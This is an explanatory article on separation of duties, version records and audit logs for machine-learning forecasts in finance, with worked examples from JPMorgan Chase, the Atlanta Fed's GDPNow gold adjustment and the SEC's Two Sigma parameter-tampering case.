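# Separation of duties and version control for machine-learning forecasts in finance

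## How financial firms build, check and release forecasts

Banks and asset managers base many of their decisions on forecasts. A lender estimates how many of its borrowers will stop paying next year, and a fund manager estimates which shares will beat the rest. Most of these forecasts come from models, quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates. Models are sometimes wrong, and people sometimes use sound models for purposes they don't suit. The industry calls the resulting possibility of loss or bad decisions "model risk".

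Two ordinary controls are relevant to that risk. Separation of duties means that no one person can make, approve and release the same change. Version control, which comes from software engineering, means keeping every past state of a program so that programmers can go back to an old one or see exactly how two differ. Both controls predate the spread of machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Machine learning has made both harder to apply to forecasts, and following a single number helps show why.

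### From account records to a published rate

On 23 February 2026 Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank still expected to lose about 3.4% of its credit-card lending to bad debts that year. The term in JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026) is the "net charge-off rate". A lender charges off a debt when it gives up on collecting it and stops counting it as an asset, and the rate is net because the lender subtracts whatever it later recovers. The ingredients for the year before are in JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Form 10-K*, the annual report that the bank files with the US securities regulator. The bank charged off $9,164 million of card debt, recovered $1,492 million, and had $231,644 million of card loans outstanding on average:

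(9,164 − 1,492) ÷ 231,644 = 3.31%

Barnum did not describe a model behind the 3.4%. The bank discloses more about a closely related number, the allowance for credit losses, which is the money it sets aside for loans it expects to go bad ($31.2 billion at the end of 2025). The work behind forecasts like these consists of four duties, which careful firms give to different people.

The first step is data ingestion, in which someone collects, checks and stores the raw records. For forecasts of card defaults, these are account histories and economic series such as the unemployment rate. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used a public dataset of 30,000 card accounts in Taiwan. Each account has 23 predictors, the input variables from which a model computes its forecast, including the credit limit, the holder's age and six months of bills and repayments. The model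 predicts whether the holder defaulted the following month, as about 22% did.

Statistical agencies revise economic series after publishing them. A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. If a modeller tests a 2020 forecast on the 2022 vintage, which includes later corrections, the test uses information that nobody had in 2020, and the model may look better than it was. A modeller who needs good results has a motive to overlook this, or to drop inconvenient accounts as bad data. Someone with no stake in the model's score has less motive to do either, which is the argument for having someone other than the modeller ingest the data.

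Modelling starts with transformations, which are calculations, such as growth rates, that a modeller applies to predictors before they go into the model. Lin and Wang merged a few rare education codes into an "other" group and split the categories into yes-or-no columns, which increased the number of predictors from 23 to 79. They left the longest payment delays ungrouped, but acknowledged that grouping them might have given a better model. Another analyst could reasonably have grouped them, and would have got different forecasts from the same records.

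They then trained the model with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each designed to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The depth of the trees is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and that governs how the model learns. The cut-off points inside the trees are parameters, the numbers a model uses when it runs. Training sets most parameters, though people set some by hand. The next step is the backtest, a trial of the forecast on past data. The modeller has a conflict of interest here because months of work depend on a good result. Someone who tries enough settings will find one that fits the past by luck.

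Someone other than the developer validates the model, checking objectively whether it is sound and fit for its use. At JPMorgan Chase, a model's users and developers build and test it, then refer it to an independent unit called Model Risk Governance and Review. That unit challenges the method and assumptions, may order more tests, and normally has to approve new models and material changes before anyone uses them. (Materiality is how much a model, or a change to it, matters to the firm's decisions or finances.) JPMorgan sometimes lets a business use a model before the review, but may then restrict what the business does with it, for instance by limiting trading. The unit also approves the tier in which the bank places each model, which makes it harder for a developer to get a lighter review by calling a model minor. A validator can catch mistakes that the developer is too close to notice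 or would rather not find. Supervisors call this kind of criticism effective challenge, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties it to expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change.

Publication turns model output into an official number, and this takes judgement. For its allowance, JPMorgan Chase takes a weighted average of five economic scenarios. People choose the weights, and during 2025 the bank moved more weight onto the bad scenarios. In what the bank calls its relative adverse scenario, US unemployment averages about two percentage points more than in the central one over eight quarters, and modelled losses on card loans are about $4.4 billion higher. If the bank averages the losses themselves, moving a tenth of the weight from the central scenario to the adverse one adds about $440 million to the allowance. A bigger allowance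 reduces this year's profit, so anyone who could both adjust the model and release the result could adjust it to produce the profit they wanted. A separate publisher also keeps a developer from releasing a version that no validator has approved.

Financial firms revise their published forecasts, and outsiders rarely learn why in any detail. Reuters reported that in May 2025 JPMorgan expected a card charge-off rate of 3.6% for 2025 and between 3.6% and 3.9% for 2026. By October the bank expected about 3.3% for 2025. *JPMorgan Says Consumers Are Resilient, Flags Tricolor Impact on Credit Losses*, a trade-press report from PYMNTS, attributed the lower figure to favourable trends in late payments. The actual rate for 2025 was 3.31%, and by February 2026 the bank had lowered its 2026 forecast to 3.4%. Either better repayment or a new model setting could explain all of these revisions, and outsiders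 cannot tell which. A firm that has kept the earlier version of its model can rerun it on the newer data to find out how much of the change came from each.

### The three lines of defence

Large banks fit these duties into a wider system called the "three lines of defence". The standard description is in *Operational risk* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international standards. The first line is the business units, which own the risks their work creates and run the controls on them. The second is a separate risk function, which forms its own view of those risks and challenges the business units' assessment. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the first two do what they should, including whether validation is independent.

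For a card forecast, the people who load the data and build the model would normally work in the card business, and the validators would work in or beside the risk function. An auditor would pull the file on a change and check whether a validator reviewed it before it went live and how any objections were handled, but would not re-estimate the charge-off rate. At JPMorgan Chase, the head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee, and to the chief executive only for administration, which makes the auditor less dependent on the managers under audit. Publication fits this scheme less neatly because official figures usually get their final form in corporate finance, which the bank does not include in any of the three lines.

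The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision supports dividing the work because losses and errors can stay hidden when one person or team holds conflicting duties and nobody else has to act alongside them. It does not require a separate department at every bank. A small bank can achieve independence by separating duties among its existing staff and having someone outside the process review the work.

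### What machine learning changes

Logistic regression, an older way to predict defaults, gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. With Lin and Wang's 79 columns, it would have about 80 parameters, which a validator could read on one page. Boosted trees can have thousands of parameters, and a large neural network can have millions. Boosted trees also have more hyperparameters, such as the number of trees, their depth, how far each new tree may move the estimate, and the share of accounts each tree trains on. Firms commonly store the trained parameters in a large file apart from the code, so a version-control tool that tracks only code will not register a change when somebody replaces that file.

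Retraining can also create new versions of a model, even if nobody edits the code. A bank may refit a model every month to take in new accounts, and each refit can change the parameters. If the bank reviews the model once a year, the model goes through a dozen versions between reviews.

Predictions can also depend on chance, because many algorithms make random choices during training. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of choices, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) writes the trained model as F(D, s), a function of the training data D and the seed s, and calls an algorithm seed-stable if its predictions vary little enough when only s changes. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that logistic regression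 training is deterministic for a given training set, so the seed has little effect on it. A random forest does depend on the seed, because it combines many decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the records and predictors.

How much the random seed matters depends on what the firm does with the forecast. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models with the same hyperparameters and different seeds. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and it stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. This suggests that seeds matter little to a bank that wants an overall picture of its card book, although the measure covers how well the models rank accounts, not the total they predict. Seeds can matter much more for individual borrowers. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100 random forests, trained with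 different seeds, that all make the same prediction for one person but split evenly between two predictions for another. The second person's prediction depends on the seed, and a lender that has not kept the seed may be unable to reproduce it. Keeping the seed is not always enough, because a different software library or machine can also change the result of a rerun, according to *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* (2024), a medical study.

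A small change can move a forecast even when no randomness is involved, as an invented example shows. A bank predicts next year's default rate by averaging the default rates of the k past years in which unemployment was closest to the level it expects next year. The number of years, k, is a hyperparameter. The bank expects unemployment of 4.4% and has five years of history.

| Year | Unemployment, first published | Unemployment, revised | Default rate |
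|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

With k = 2 and the first-published figures, the nearest years are 3 and 4, and the forecast is (3.1 + 3.9) ÷ 2 = 3.50%. With k = 3, year 2 is also included, and the forecast is (2.7 + 3.1 + 3.9) ÷ 3 = 3.23%. With k = 2 and the revised series, year 4 is 0.6 points from the target and year 2 is 0.5 points away, so year 2 replaces year 4 and the forecast is (2.7 + 3.1) ÷ 2 = 2.90%. The code is the same in all three runs. On a card book the size of JPMorgan's in 2025, the change of k would lower expected losses by about $620 million from the first run, and the revision would lower them by about $1.4 billion.

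Changes to a model or its data are often small. In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase refined a historical data series used in one of its value-at-risk models, which estimate how much the firm's positions could lose in a day. The bank calculates that if it had used the refined series from the start of 2024, its average value-at-risk for that year would have been $2 million lower than the $47 million it reported. To make such a comparison, a firm needs to know exactly which model and data it used before.

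### Version record, audit log and inventory

That knowledge belongs in a version record, a stored list of the data, code, settings and trained parameters that together identify one version of a forecast. For the invented bank's 3.50% forecast, the record would contain the program, the first-published unemployment series, the default rates, the expected 4.4% and k = 2. If a model makes random choices, the record also needs its seed and library versions.

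An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what to a system, kept so that nobody can alter it undetected. A typical entry would show that a named analyst changed k from 2 to 3 on the afternoon of 4 March and that a named validator approved the change an hour later. The model inventory is the firm's register of its models, and it covers more than the log but in less detail. It lists each model's owner, uses, risk rating and status, and managers use it to find out which models exist and who is responsible for them. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025) from OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, an inventory entry also includes the model's version, developer, reviewer and approver. The version links the inventory to the version record.

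The inventory, the log and the version records can fail separately, though people confuse them, partly because one piece of software may hold all three. Suppose the bank has the log entry about k but has overwritten the old unemployment series with the revised one. It can tell who changed k, but it can't reproduce the 3.50% forecast from before the change, because a rerun with k = 2 now gives 2.90%. A bank with perfect version records but no log can rebuild every forecast, but it can't establish whether the validator approved the new k before the forecast was released. A forecast that a team runs from a spreadsheet and never entered in the inventory may well have neither a log nor version records, because nobody outside the team knew to ask for them.

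## A proposed pipeline for economic forecasts: four duties and a version for every change

Version records and logs take less work to keep if the forecasting system writes them as it runs, because nobody has to reconstruct them later. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025) proposes such a system for nowcasts, which are estimates of the current state of the economy, usually of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Official GDP figures appear weeks after a quarter ends, and banks, insurers and asset managers often have to adjust their portfolios before then.

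In this review article, Attolico calls the pipeline a conceptual workflow and reports no trial of it in a firm. The article therefore tells us what one specialist considers good practice, but does not show that the practice prevents errors.

### Three layers, four duties

The first layer of the pipeline stores data. Every run retrieves the data vintage of a chosen date, including its gaps. On 10 March, a forecaster may have February's employment figures but only January's trade figures. Forecasters call this uneven end of the dataset the "ragged edge". The first layer also transforms the data, using only what was available on the chosen date. If a transformation subtracts a series' average, for example, the average can't include later months.

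The second layer trains several models side by side, from simple regressions to neural networks. A leakage check then looks for any predictor with a time stamp later than the date of the forecast. The system also flags models that repeatedly perform worse than a crude benchmark, such as a random walk, which predicts that nothing will change.

The third layer assembles what the firm will publish: the forecast, an interval around it, and a breakdown of which data drove it. The interval comes from a block bootstrap. The program draws runs of consecutive months at random from the historical record, joins them into, say, 1,000 alternative histories, and makes the forecast again from each one. The middle 950 results give a 95% interval. Drawing runs rather than single months preserves the link between one month and the next. If the interval is too wide, the system uses a simple benchmark instead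 and marks the machine-learning forecast as unreliable.

Attolico also wants firms to separate data ingestion, modelling, validation and publication, but gives this only one sentence, and the three layers don't match the four duties. The leakage check and performance tests are in the same layer as training, so if a firm assigned each layer to one team, the developers would be testing their own models.

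Automating the leakage check removes the checker's career incentives, but the check is still only as reliable as the time stamps it reads. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (Muralidhar, Muthiah and colleagues, 2021) describes modellers who used employment data without realising that each month's figures come out the following month. If the person loading January's figures stamps them "January" instead of with their February release date, the automated check will pass them. A program also can't judge whether a predictor makes economic sense.

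### The roles at a bank in 2021

Muralidhar and colleagues worked at Virginia Tech and at the Bank of New York Mellon, which holds and settles securities for other firms. On a typical day, about 2% of the US Treasuries and mortgage-backed securities due to change hands don't reach the buyer on time. The bank built a machine-learning service that forecasts these failures by 1:30 p.m. New York time. The paper describes mistakes the team encountered while building this and similar systems, and lists the four groups that worked on the bank's models at the time.

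| Duty in Attolico's pipeline | Nearest role at the bank in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Data ingestion | Data steward, who holds the datasets and sets performance standards |
| Modelling | Model developer, who designs the algorithms |
| Validation | Model certification authority, a group that checks compliance with standards and risk levels |
| Publication | Model engineer, who puts models into production and tracks their performance |

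The last row is the loosest match. The publisher of a quarterly GDP nowcast has time to look at each number before releasing it. With a daily forecasting service, the publisher has much less time, and the important decision comes earlier, when the engineer puts the model into production. A firm that wants an independent check on publication for such a service has to do most of the checking before deployment.

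One of the mistakes in the catalogue is a reason to have a separate validator. Some developers at the bank were predicting which customers would leave. Few customers do, so the program makes extra training examples of leavers, which is normal practice. If it does this before the test data is set aside, near-copies of the same customers can end up in both the training and test sets. When Muralidhar and colleagues ran the exercise with the mistake, 83% of the customers the model flagged as leavers were leavers, compared with 48% without it. A validator who had set aside a test set beforehand and kept it hidden would have seen the lower figure.

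Another mistake in the catalogue came from dividing the work. When data are sensitive, a separate team may clean them by hand before giving them to the modellers. If that team doesn't record what it did, nobody can repeat the cleaning when the model goes into production, and the rebuilt pipeline produces different data, "often with surprising impact on the models". So giving data ingestion to someone else can make a forecast harder to reproduce unless that person keeps a record.

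### Building a version record

Under Attolico's rule, any change to the predictors, transformations, hyperparameters or bootstrap procedure creates a new, traceable version. Historical comparisons are legitimate "only under identical configurations". The data, random seed and software can also change the forecast, so a full version record includes all seven parts.

The invented bank's 3.50% forecast is the average default rate of the two past years with unemployment closest to the expected 4.4%. In this example, the bank also published a bootstrap interval. To make the record, the bank first saves a data snapshot containing its five years of unemployment and default figures as they stood that morning, together with the expected 4.4%. It stores the snapshot where nobody can overwrite it. Next it notes the code commit, the identifier that a version-control program gives to a saved state of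 the code.

Third are the transformation settings, which specify whether the program compares years by the level of unemployment or by its change from the year before. The hyperparameters are k = 2 and, for the bootstrap, the length of the blocks and the number of alternative histories. The bootstrap, unlike the averaging, uses random numbers, so the bank also needs the random seed. The software environment is the operating system, the programming language and the exact version of every library. Engineers often package these into a single file.

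The record ends with the trained parameters, because they exist only after training. The averaging rule has none, but for boosted trees this part of the record would be the file of cut-off points.

The bank now needs a name for this version that nobody can give to a different version by accident. It can use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and it should be practically impossible to find two different files that give the same one. If the bank used a label such as "version 12" instead, someone may edit a setting and forget to change the number.

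SHA-256, a common hash, produces 64 characters. Suppose the bank's transformation file contains a single digit, 1 for the level of unemployment or 2 for its yearly change. The SHA-256 hash of "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, with no visible relation between the two. A stray line break at the end of the file would also change the hash. The bank hashes each of the seven parts, lists the results in a fixed order and hashes the list to get the version's identifier.

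| Part of the record | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | First-published figures | Same |
| Code commit | Saved program | Same |
| Transformation settings | 1 (6b86b273…) | 2 (d4735e3a…) |
| Hyperparameters | k = 2, bootstrap settings | Same |
| Random seed | Seed for the bootstrap | Same |
| Software environment | Packaged libraries | Same |
| Trained parameters | None | None |
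| Identifier of the version | Hash of the list | A different hash |
| Forecast | 3.50% | 2.90% |

The new forecast comes from comparing yearly changes in unemployment. Unemployment was 5.9% in year 5, so an expected 4.4% means a fall of 1.5 points. In the bank's records, unemployment rose every year, by 0.4 points in year 2, 0.3 in year 3, 0.6 in year 4 and 1.1 in year 5. The years with the closest changes are therefore 3 and 2, and the forecast is (3.1 + 2.7) ÷ 2 = 2.90%.

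The bank also gets 2.90% if it keeps the old transformation and uses the revised unemployment figures. Someone who saw only the published number couldn't tell the two versions apart, but their identifiers would differ. The new version is a poor one because it predicts a year of falling unemployment from years in which unemployment rose. A person has to notice this problem, since the identifier doesn't show it.

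A hash also can't restore a file, so a bank that keeps the hash of a dataset but deletes the dataset can never rerun the forecast. Someone who can change both a file and its stored hash can hide the change. Muralidhar and colleagues recommended an independent system that receives every forecast together with the data behind it and stamps both with the date. Developers who can't write to that system can't alter the record of their own forecasts. The same precaution should apply to settings kept in a shared database, which was the weak point at the hedge-fund manager Two Sigma.

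Computing two identifiers also helps. The first covers the configuration, which consists of the code, transformations, hyperparameters, seed and software. The second covers a particular run, and adds the data and the trained parameters. A nowcast that takes in new data every few days then has many runs under one configuration, and a computer can check whether comparisons follow Attolico's rule.

Attolico's audit log holds the data sources, release calendars, model versions and calculation settings. The list doesn't include who did what, so a log with only these items couldn't prove that the firm had separated the four duties.

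### Rerunning a published number

To reproduce the 3.50%, a validator looks up the identifier stored beside it, fetches the seven parts and hashes each one again. If a hash doesn't match, that file has changed, and the validator can stop. If they all match, the validator rebuilds the software environment, runs the program and compares the result with the published number. Ideally the validator does this without the developer's help, because anything the developer has to explain is missing from the record.

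Revised data are the most familiar obstacle. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, reported in *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025) that the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.3%. In its second estimate, BEA changed this only slightly, to 0.2%, but cut the growth of final sales to private domestic buyers, a measure of underlying demand, from 3.0% to 2.5%. A model that used the sales series would have received a noticeably different input. A validator who downloads the data again, instead of using the snapshot, is testing a different run.

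Results can also differ between runs when every file is identical. Computers store most decimal numbers with a tiny rounding error, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors split a long sum among thousands of units, and some programs add the pieces in whatever order they arrive, which can change from run to run. The differences usually stay tiny, but if an account lies almost exactly on a cut-off in a decision tree, even a tiny difference can send it down the other branch and alter the rest of the training.

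With the stored parameters, the validator can check the forecast in two steps. First, the validator loads them and recomputes the forecast without any training, and the result should match the original to many decimal places. Then the validator trains the model again from the data and checks whether the result falls within a tolerance the firm set beforehand. A firm that saved no parameters can run only the second test, and if the numbers differ, it may not know whether the hardware or an unrecorded change caused the difference.

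Neither test works if someone adjusted the output by hand and the record omits the adjustment. The record should also include any weights a bank chooses for its economic scenarios.

### The gold adjustment to GDPNow

In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, publicly described a change to GDPNow, its nowcast of US growth, in unusual detail. GDPNow uses regressions and related statistical methods that are older than most machine learning, but like a machine-learning model, it has predictors, transformations and settings.

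On 26 February 2025, GDPNow estimated first-quarter growth at an annual rate of 2.3%. The estimate fell to −1.5% two days later and to −2.8% on 3 March. A new report had shown a surge in imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP because spending on foreign goods isn't American production. Much of the surge was gold. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, explained that owners were moving gold from foreign vaults to American ones in case of tariffs. Nobody consumed this gold, and BEA leaves it out of GDP, but GDPNow treated it like any other import.

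Nobody had changed the model between 26 and 28 February. Pat Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, changed the code over the following days, and from 6 March the bank published two versions. The Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025) explains that the new version subtracts gold from both imports and exports. An early trade report each month doesn't separate gold from other industrial materials, so the new version discards that part of the report and fills the gap with a small statistical model of five variables. The document also gives that model's settings (six months of history for each variable and a shrinkage parameter of 0.25). Under Attolico's rule, the new data source, the new transformation and the new hyperparameters would each be enough to make this a new version.

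The description is part of a public list of changes to GDPNow since 2017, with dates and equations. The detail matters because official data include several figures for "gold imports". As the Atlanta Fed's *The Switch Changing Conditions behind New GDPNow Model* (2025) explains, the figure in the main trade report had stayed below $4 billion a month since 2020, because most of the new gold bars were in another category, "finished metal shapes". Another series, which counts the bars as gold, averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. The main report comes out at 8:30 a.m. and the other series at 10 a.m. the same day, so a snapshot labeled only with a date may not identify which data the model had.

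The final slides for the quarter, from the Atlanta Fed (2025), contain the history of both estimates.

| Date in 2025 | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 26 March | −1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 April | −3.7% | −1.4% |
| 24 April | −2.5% | −0.4% |
| 29 April (final) | −2.7% | −1.5% |

The standard estimate had been −2.3% on 5 March. If the bank had switched models without saying so, readers would have seen growth jump from −2.3% to 0.4% within a week and might have thought the economy had recovered. With both versions, readers can see that 0.7 points of the 2.7-point jump came from the standard version rising as new data arrived, and that the other 2.0 points are the difference between the versions on 12 March.

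An outsider could independently get close to the adjusted figure. The Econbrowser blog post *Nowcasts accounting for Gold Imports* (2025) roughly adjusted the 6 March estimate and got 0.55%.

Even a careful publishing process can introduce errors at the last step. In the slides, the first two rows of the gold-adjusted table are dated 6 and 7 March and show growth of 3.1% and 2.5%. Those are the official figures for the last two quarters of 2024, with the wrong labels. A hurried reader could think the new version initially predicted a boom.

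The first official estimate was −0.3%. The standard version had missed by 2.4 points and the adjusted one by only 1.2, but the adjusted version was less accurate on trade, the one component that the adjustment was meant to fix. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025), trade took 4.83 points off growth, while the standard version had predicted 5.26 and the adjusted version 4.05. Both versions also underestimated the build-up of inventories by almost two points. The adjusted version's error on trade partly cancelled its error on inventories, whereas the standard version's error on trade added to it. The better argument for the change is that BEA leaves this gold out of GDP, so a model meant to predict BEA's figure should do so too.

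The bank made the adjusted version its standard on 30 April, the day of the official estimate. It had announced the switch beforehand, so it couldn't have chosen the version after seeing which was more accurate. Forecasts for the second quarter also began that day, so most of the break caused by the switch fell between one quarter's series of forecasts and the next.

The accuracy statistics still contained a break. For the first quarter of 2025, the bank's calculation uses the adjusted forecasts from 26 February, although they went public only on 6 March. The bank disclosed this. It puts the average error of the final forecasts since 2021 at 0.65 points. Over those 17 quarters, using the standard version's final forecast instead would add about (2.4 − 1.2) ÷ 17 = 0.07 points, making the average roughly 0.72. Under Attolico's rule, neither average is a fair test of the current model, because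 GDPNow also changed in 2022 and 2023. To test the current model, the bank would have to rerun it on old data vintages. But people who relied on GDPNow may care more about how accurate the published forecasts were, whichever version produced them. A strict rule against comparing across configurations would prevent the bank from measuring this, so it seems better to allow the comparison and label it.

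GDPNow's estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 jumped from 2.7% to 5.4% on 8 January 2026, mostly because of trade. It ended at 3.0%, against a first official figure of 1.4%. Cetina, in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, blamed precious metals for the jump and suggested that adjusting for gold alone had been too narrow. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) attributes the jump to data releases and doesn't mention metals. Cetina also said that BEA makes no comparable adjustment for silver, platinum or palladium. If so, removing them from GDPNow might give a truer picture of the economy, but it would make the model worse at predicting official GDP.

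The episode is weak evidence about separation of duties. Pendered's account credits Higgins with both the original model and the new code, and it names no independent reviewer. The slides describe GDPNow as free of judgemental adjustments, which is true of the arithmetic. But the decision to change the arithmetic after seeing a strange result was a judgement, though it may well have been a good one. A bank developer who did the same would look much like one who keeps adjusting a model until it gives a welcome answer. Publishing both versions, with a fixed date for the switch, is a decent way to show the difference.

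### Can anyone review every version?

One objection is that a version for every change would create more work than reviewers could handle. A hyperparameter search might try four values for each of five settings, producing 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations in an afternoon. A bank that retrains 40 models every month also produces 480 new sets of parameters a year. At two days each, reviewing them would take 960 working days, a year's work for more than four full-time validators.

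The usual answer is to record every version and review only material changes. A program can write a version record in seconds without human work, even for trials that a developer discards. People then review the versions that the firm wants to use and whose changes could affect its decisions. Muralidhar and colleagues had a good reason to keep records of the other versions. In their example, tuning raised the model's main score for departing customers from 0.86 to 0.89, and they wanted firms to document the search thoroughly enough for others to reproduce it.

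The reply is right about recording, but deciding which changes are material is harder, and GDPNow shows how that judgement can fail. The Atlanta Fed later ran the gold-adjusted version back to 26 February, just before the import surge entered the data, and its forecast for that day was nearly identical to the standard version's. A reviewer comparing the two that day would have classed the adjustment as immaterial, but four weeks later the forecasts were two percentage points apart.

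The same thing had happened in the other direction in 2020. GDPNow used to replace any monthly figure that was extremely far from its series' usual range (more than ten times the interquartile range). This rule made very little difference until February 2020, but in March it began to treat the real surge in unemployment claims as an outlier, and the bank dropped the rule from 30 April.

So a firm should compare two versions on old vintages from bad periods and on invented extreme values, as well as on today's data. It should send some kinds of change, such as a new data source or a rule about outliers, to a reviewer whatever the results. It also has to rerun the whole model, because the effect of a transformation is hard to guess. The Atlanta Fed calculated that simply removing the gold would raise the growth forecast by 3.6 points. In the model, the difference was only a little more than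 half that, partly because the model gives the monthly trade data less than full weight.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a bank reviews only changes that move its default forecast by at least 0.10 points, and a developer makes six changes of 0.08 points in the same direction. None reaches the threshold, but together they move the forecast by 0.48 points, or about $1.1 billion of expected losses on a card book like JPMorgan Chase's. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one a validator reviewed, instead of with the one before it. It also shouldn't let the developer decide which changes are material.

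With these additions the reply seems sound, but only for changes to the model. The forecast that alarmed people on 28 February came from code that nobody had touched, so no system for reviewing changes would have sent it to a validator. Attolico's pipeline monitors for such cases by comparing each forecast with simple benchmarks and flagging sudden shifts in what drives the result. A fall of almost four points in two days would surely have set off an alarm, but the alarm couldn't have shown whether the economy or the model was at fault. To determine that, someone had to discover that the "finished metal shapes" category included gold bars.

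## Two Sigma: model parameters that anyone could change

Two Sigma, a hedge-fund firm in New York, manages more than $60 billion and trades on the forecasts of computer models. By March 2019, some employees had noticed that many colleagues could change the parameters of certain models without anyone else's approval. The firm did not fix this weakness until August 2023. By then, a researcher had changed fourteen models, and some clients had earned about $165 million less than they would have with the approved parameters.

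Most of this account comes from a 16 January 2025 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers. The SEC (2025) found that Two Sigma had breached its duty to clients by failing to deal with a weakness it knew about, and had failed to supervise the researcher. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

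### Code in one place, parameters in another

Two Sigma kept its models' code in a controlled file called the Jar, which only engineers could update. Researchers had to go through an engineer to change a formula, so the person who wrote a change couldn't also release it.

Some machine-learning parameters were too large to store in the Jar, so the firm kept them in a database called celFS. Many employees could write to celFS, including researchers whose own models depended on it.

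Anyone who changed these parameters could alter a forecast without changing the code in the Jar. Securing the Jar therefore protected only part of each model.

New models at the firm went through an approval procedure called PAM, and small changes to existing models went through a shorter one called Mini-PAM. An engineer could enforce the procedure for code in the Jar by declining to install a change that lacked approval. For parameters in celFS, the procedure worked only if the researcher chose to use it. The database did not lock a model's parameters after the model was approved.

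### From the first warning to the new policies

Employees identified the problem in or before March 2019, and an internal memorandum described it again in January 2022. In May 2022 somebody accidentally overwrote parameters. In June the firm introduced a system of tickets, which are short electronic records of changes, but nobody had to review the parameter changes they recorded. The firm discovered the researcher's changes in August 2023 and only then began to address the weakness itself. It introduced new policies in October.

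The changes probably began while the firm was waiting. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which summarises a later lawsuit against the researcher, dates them from November 2021 to August 2023, a period of 21 months. If the firm had restricted the database in 2019, it would have done so more than two years before the first change. If it had acted promptly on the January 2022 memorandum, the changes could have ended after two or three months. When the tickets arrived in June 2022, two thirds of the period still remained.

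It is less clear why the firm waited. In March 2023 it disclosed that a dispute between its two founders over organisation and succession was affecting employees' ability to carry out important engineering and research projects. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) notes that the researcher blamed this dispute for the weak controls. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a 2023 disclosure is weak evidence about a decision made in 2019. The firm may simply have waited because restricting a database that researchers use constantly slows their work immediately, while the benefit is invisible until something goes wrong.

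### How a decorrelation parameter works

A fund gains little from a forecast that duplicates a good one it already has. Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Two Sigma required new models to make predictions that complemented those of its existing models. Decorrelation parameters help a model meet this requirement by subtracting whatever its signal shares with an existing forecast. The researcher's changes involved these parameters.

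An invented example shows what such a change does. Call the existing forecast x and scale it so that its variance is 1. A researcher builds a new signal, s, which is mostly a copy of x with some independent noise, e, that also has a variance of 1:

s = 0.8x + 0.6e

The variance of s is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its correlation with x is 0.8. Before the model issues its forecast, it subtracts b times the existing forecast, where b is the decorrelation parameter:

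forecast = s − bx = (0.8 − b)x + 0.6e

When b = 0.8, the x terms cancel and the forecast is 0.6e, which has no correlation with x. When b = 0, nothing is subtracted and the correlation returns to 0.8. For values in between, the correlation is (0.8 − b) ÷ √((0.8 − b)² + 0.36).

To see why anyone would want to change b, suppose that x has a correlation of 0.05 with the share returns the fund is trying to predict, and that e has a correlation of 0.01 with them, so it isn't pure noise. Correlations this small are normal for share prices, and a fund that makes thousands of trades can profit from them.

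| Decorrelation parameter b | Correlation with the existing forecast | Correlation with returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.046 |

With b = 0, the model looks more than four times as good at predicting returns as it did with b = 0.8. The improvement comes entirely from x, which the fund already had. If the firm pays researchers according to how well their models perform, and believes this model is still independent of the others, it will pay for the same forecast twice.

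Changing b also changes the clients' portfolios. Suppose the fund scales the two forecasts to the same variance, adds them together and sizes its trades in proportion to the total. With b = 0.8, the total is x + e, which has a variance of 2, half of it from x. With b = 0, the total is 1.8x + 0.6e, which has a variance of 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6, 90% of it from x. The fund's trades are then typically √(3.6 ÷ 2) = 1.34 times as large as it intended, and they depend mostly on one idea.

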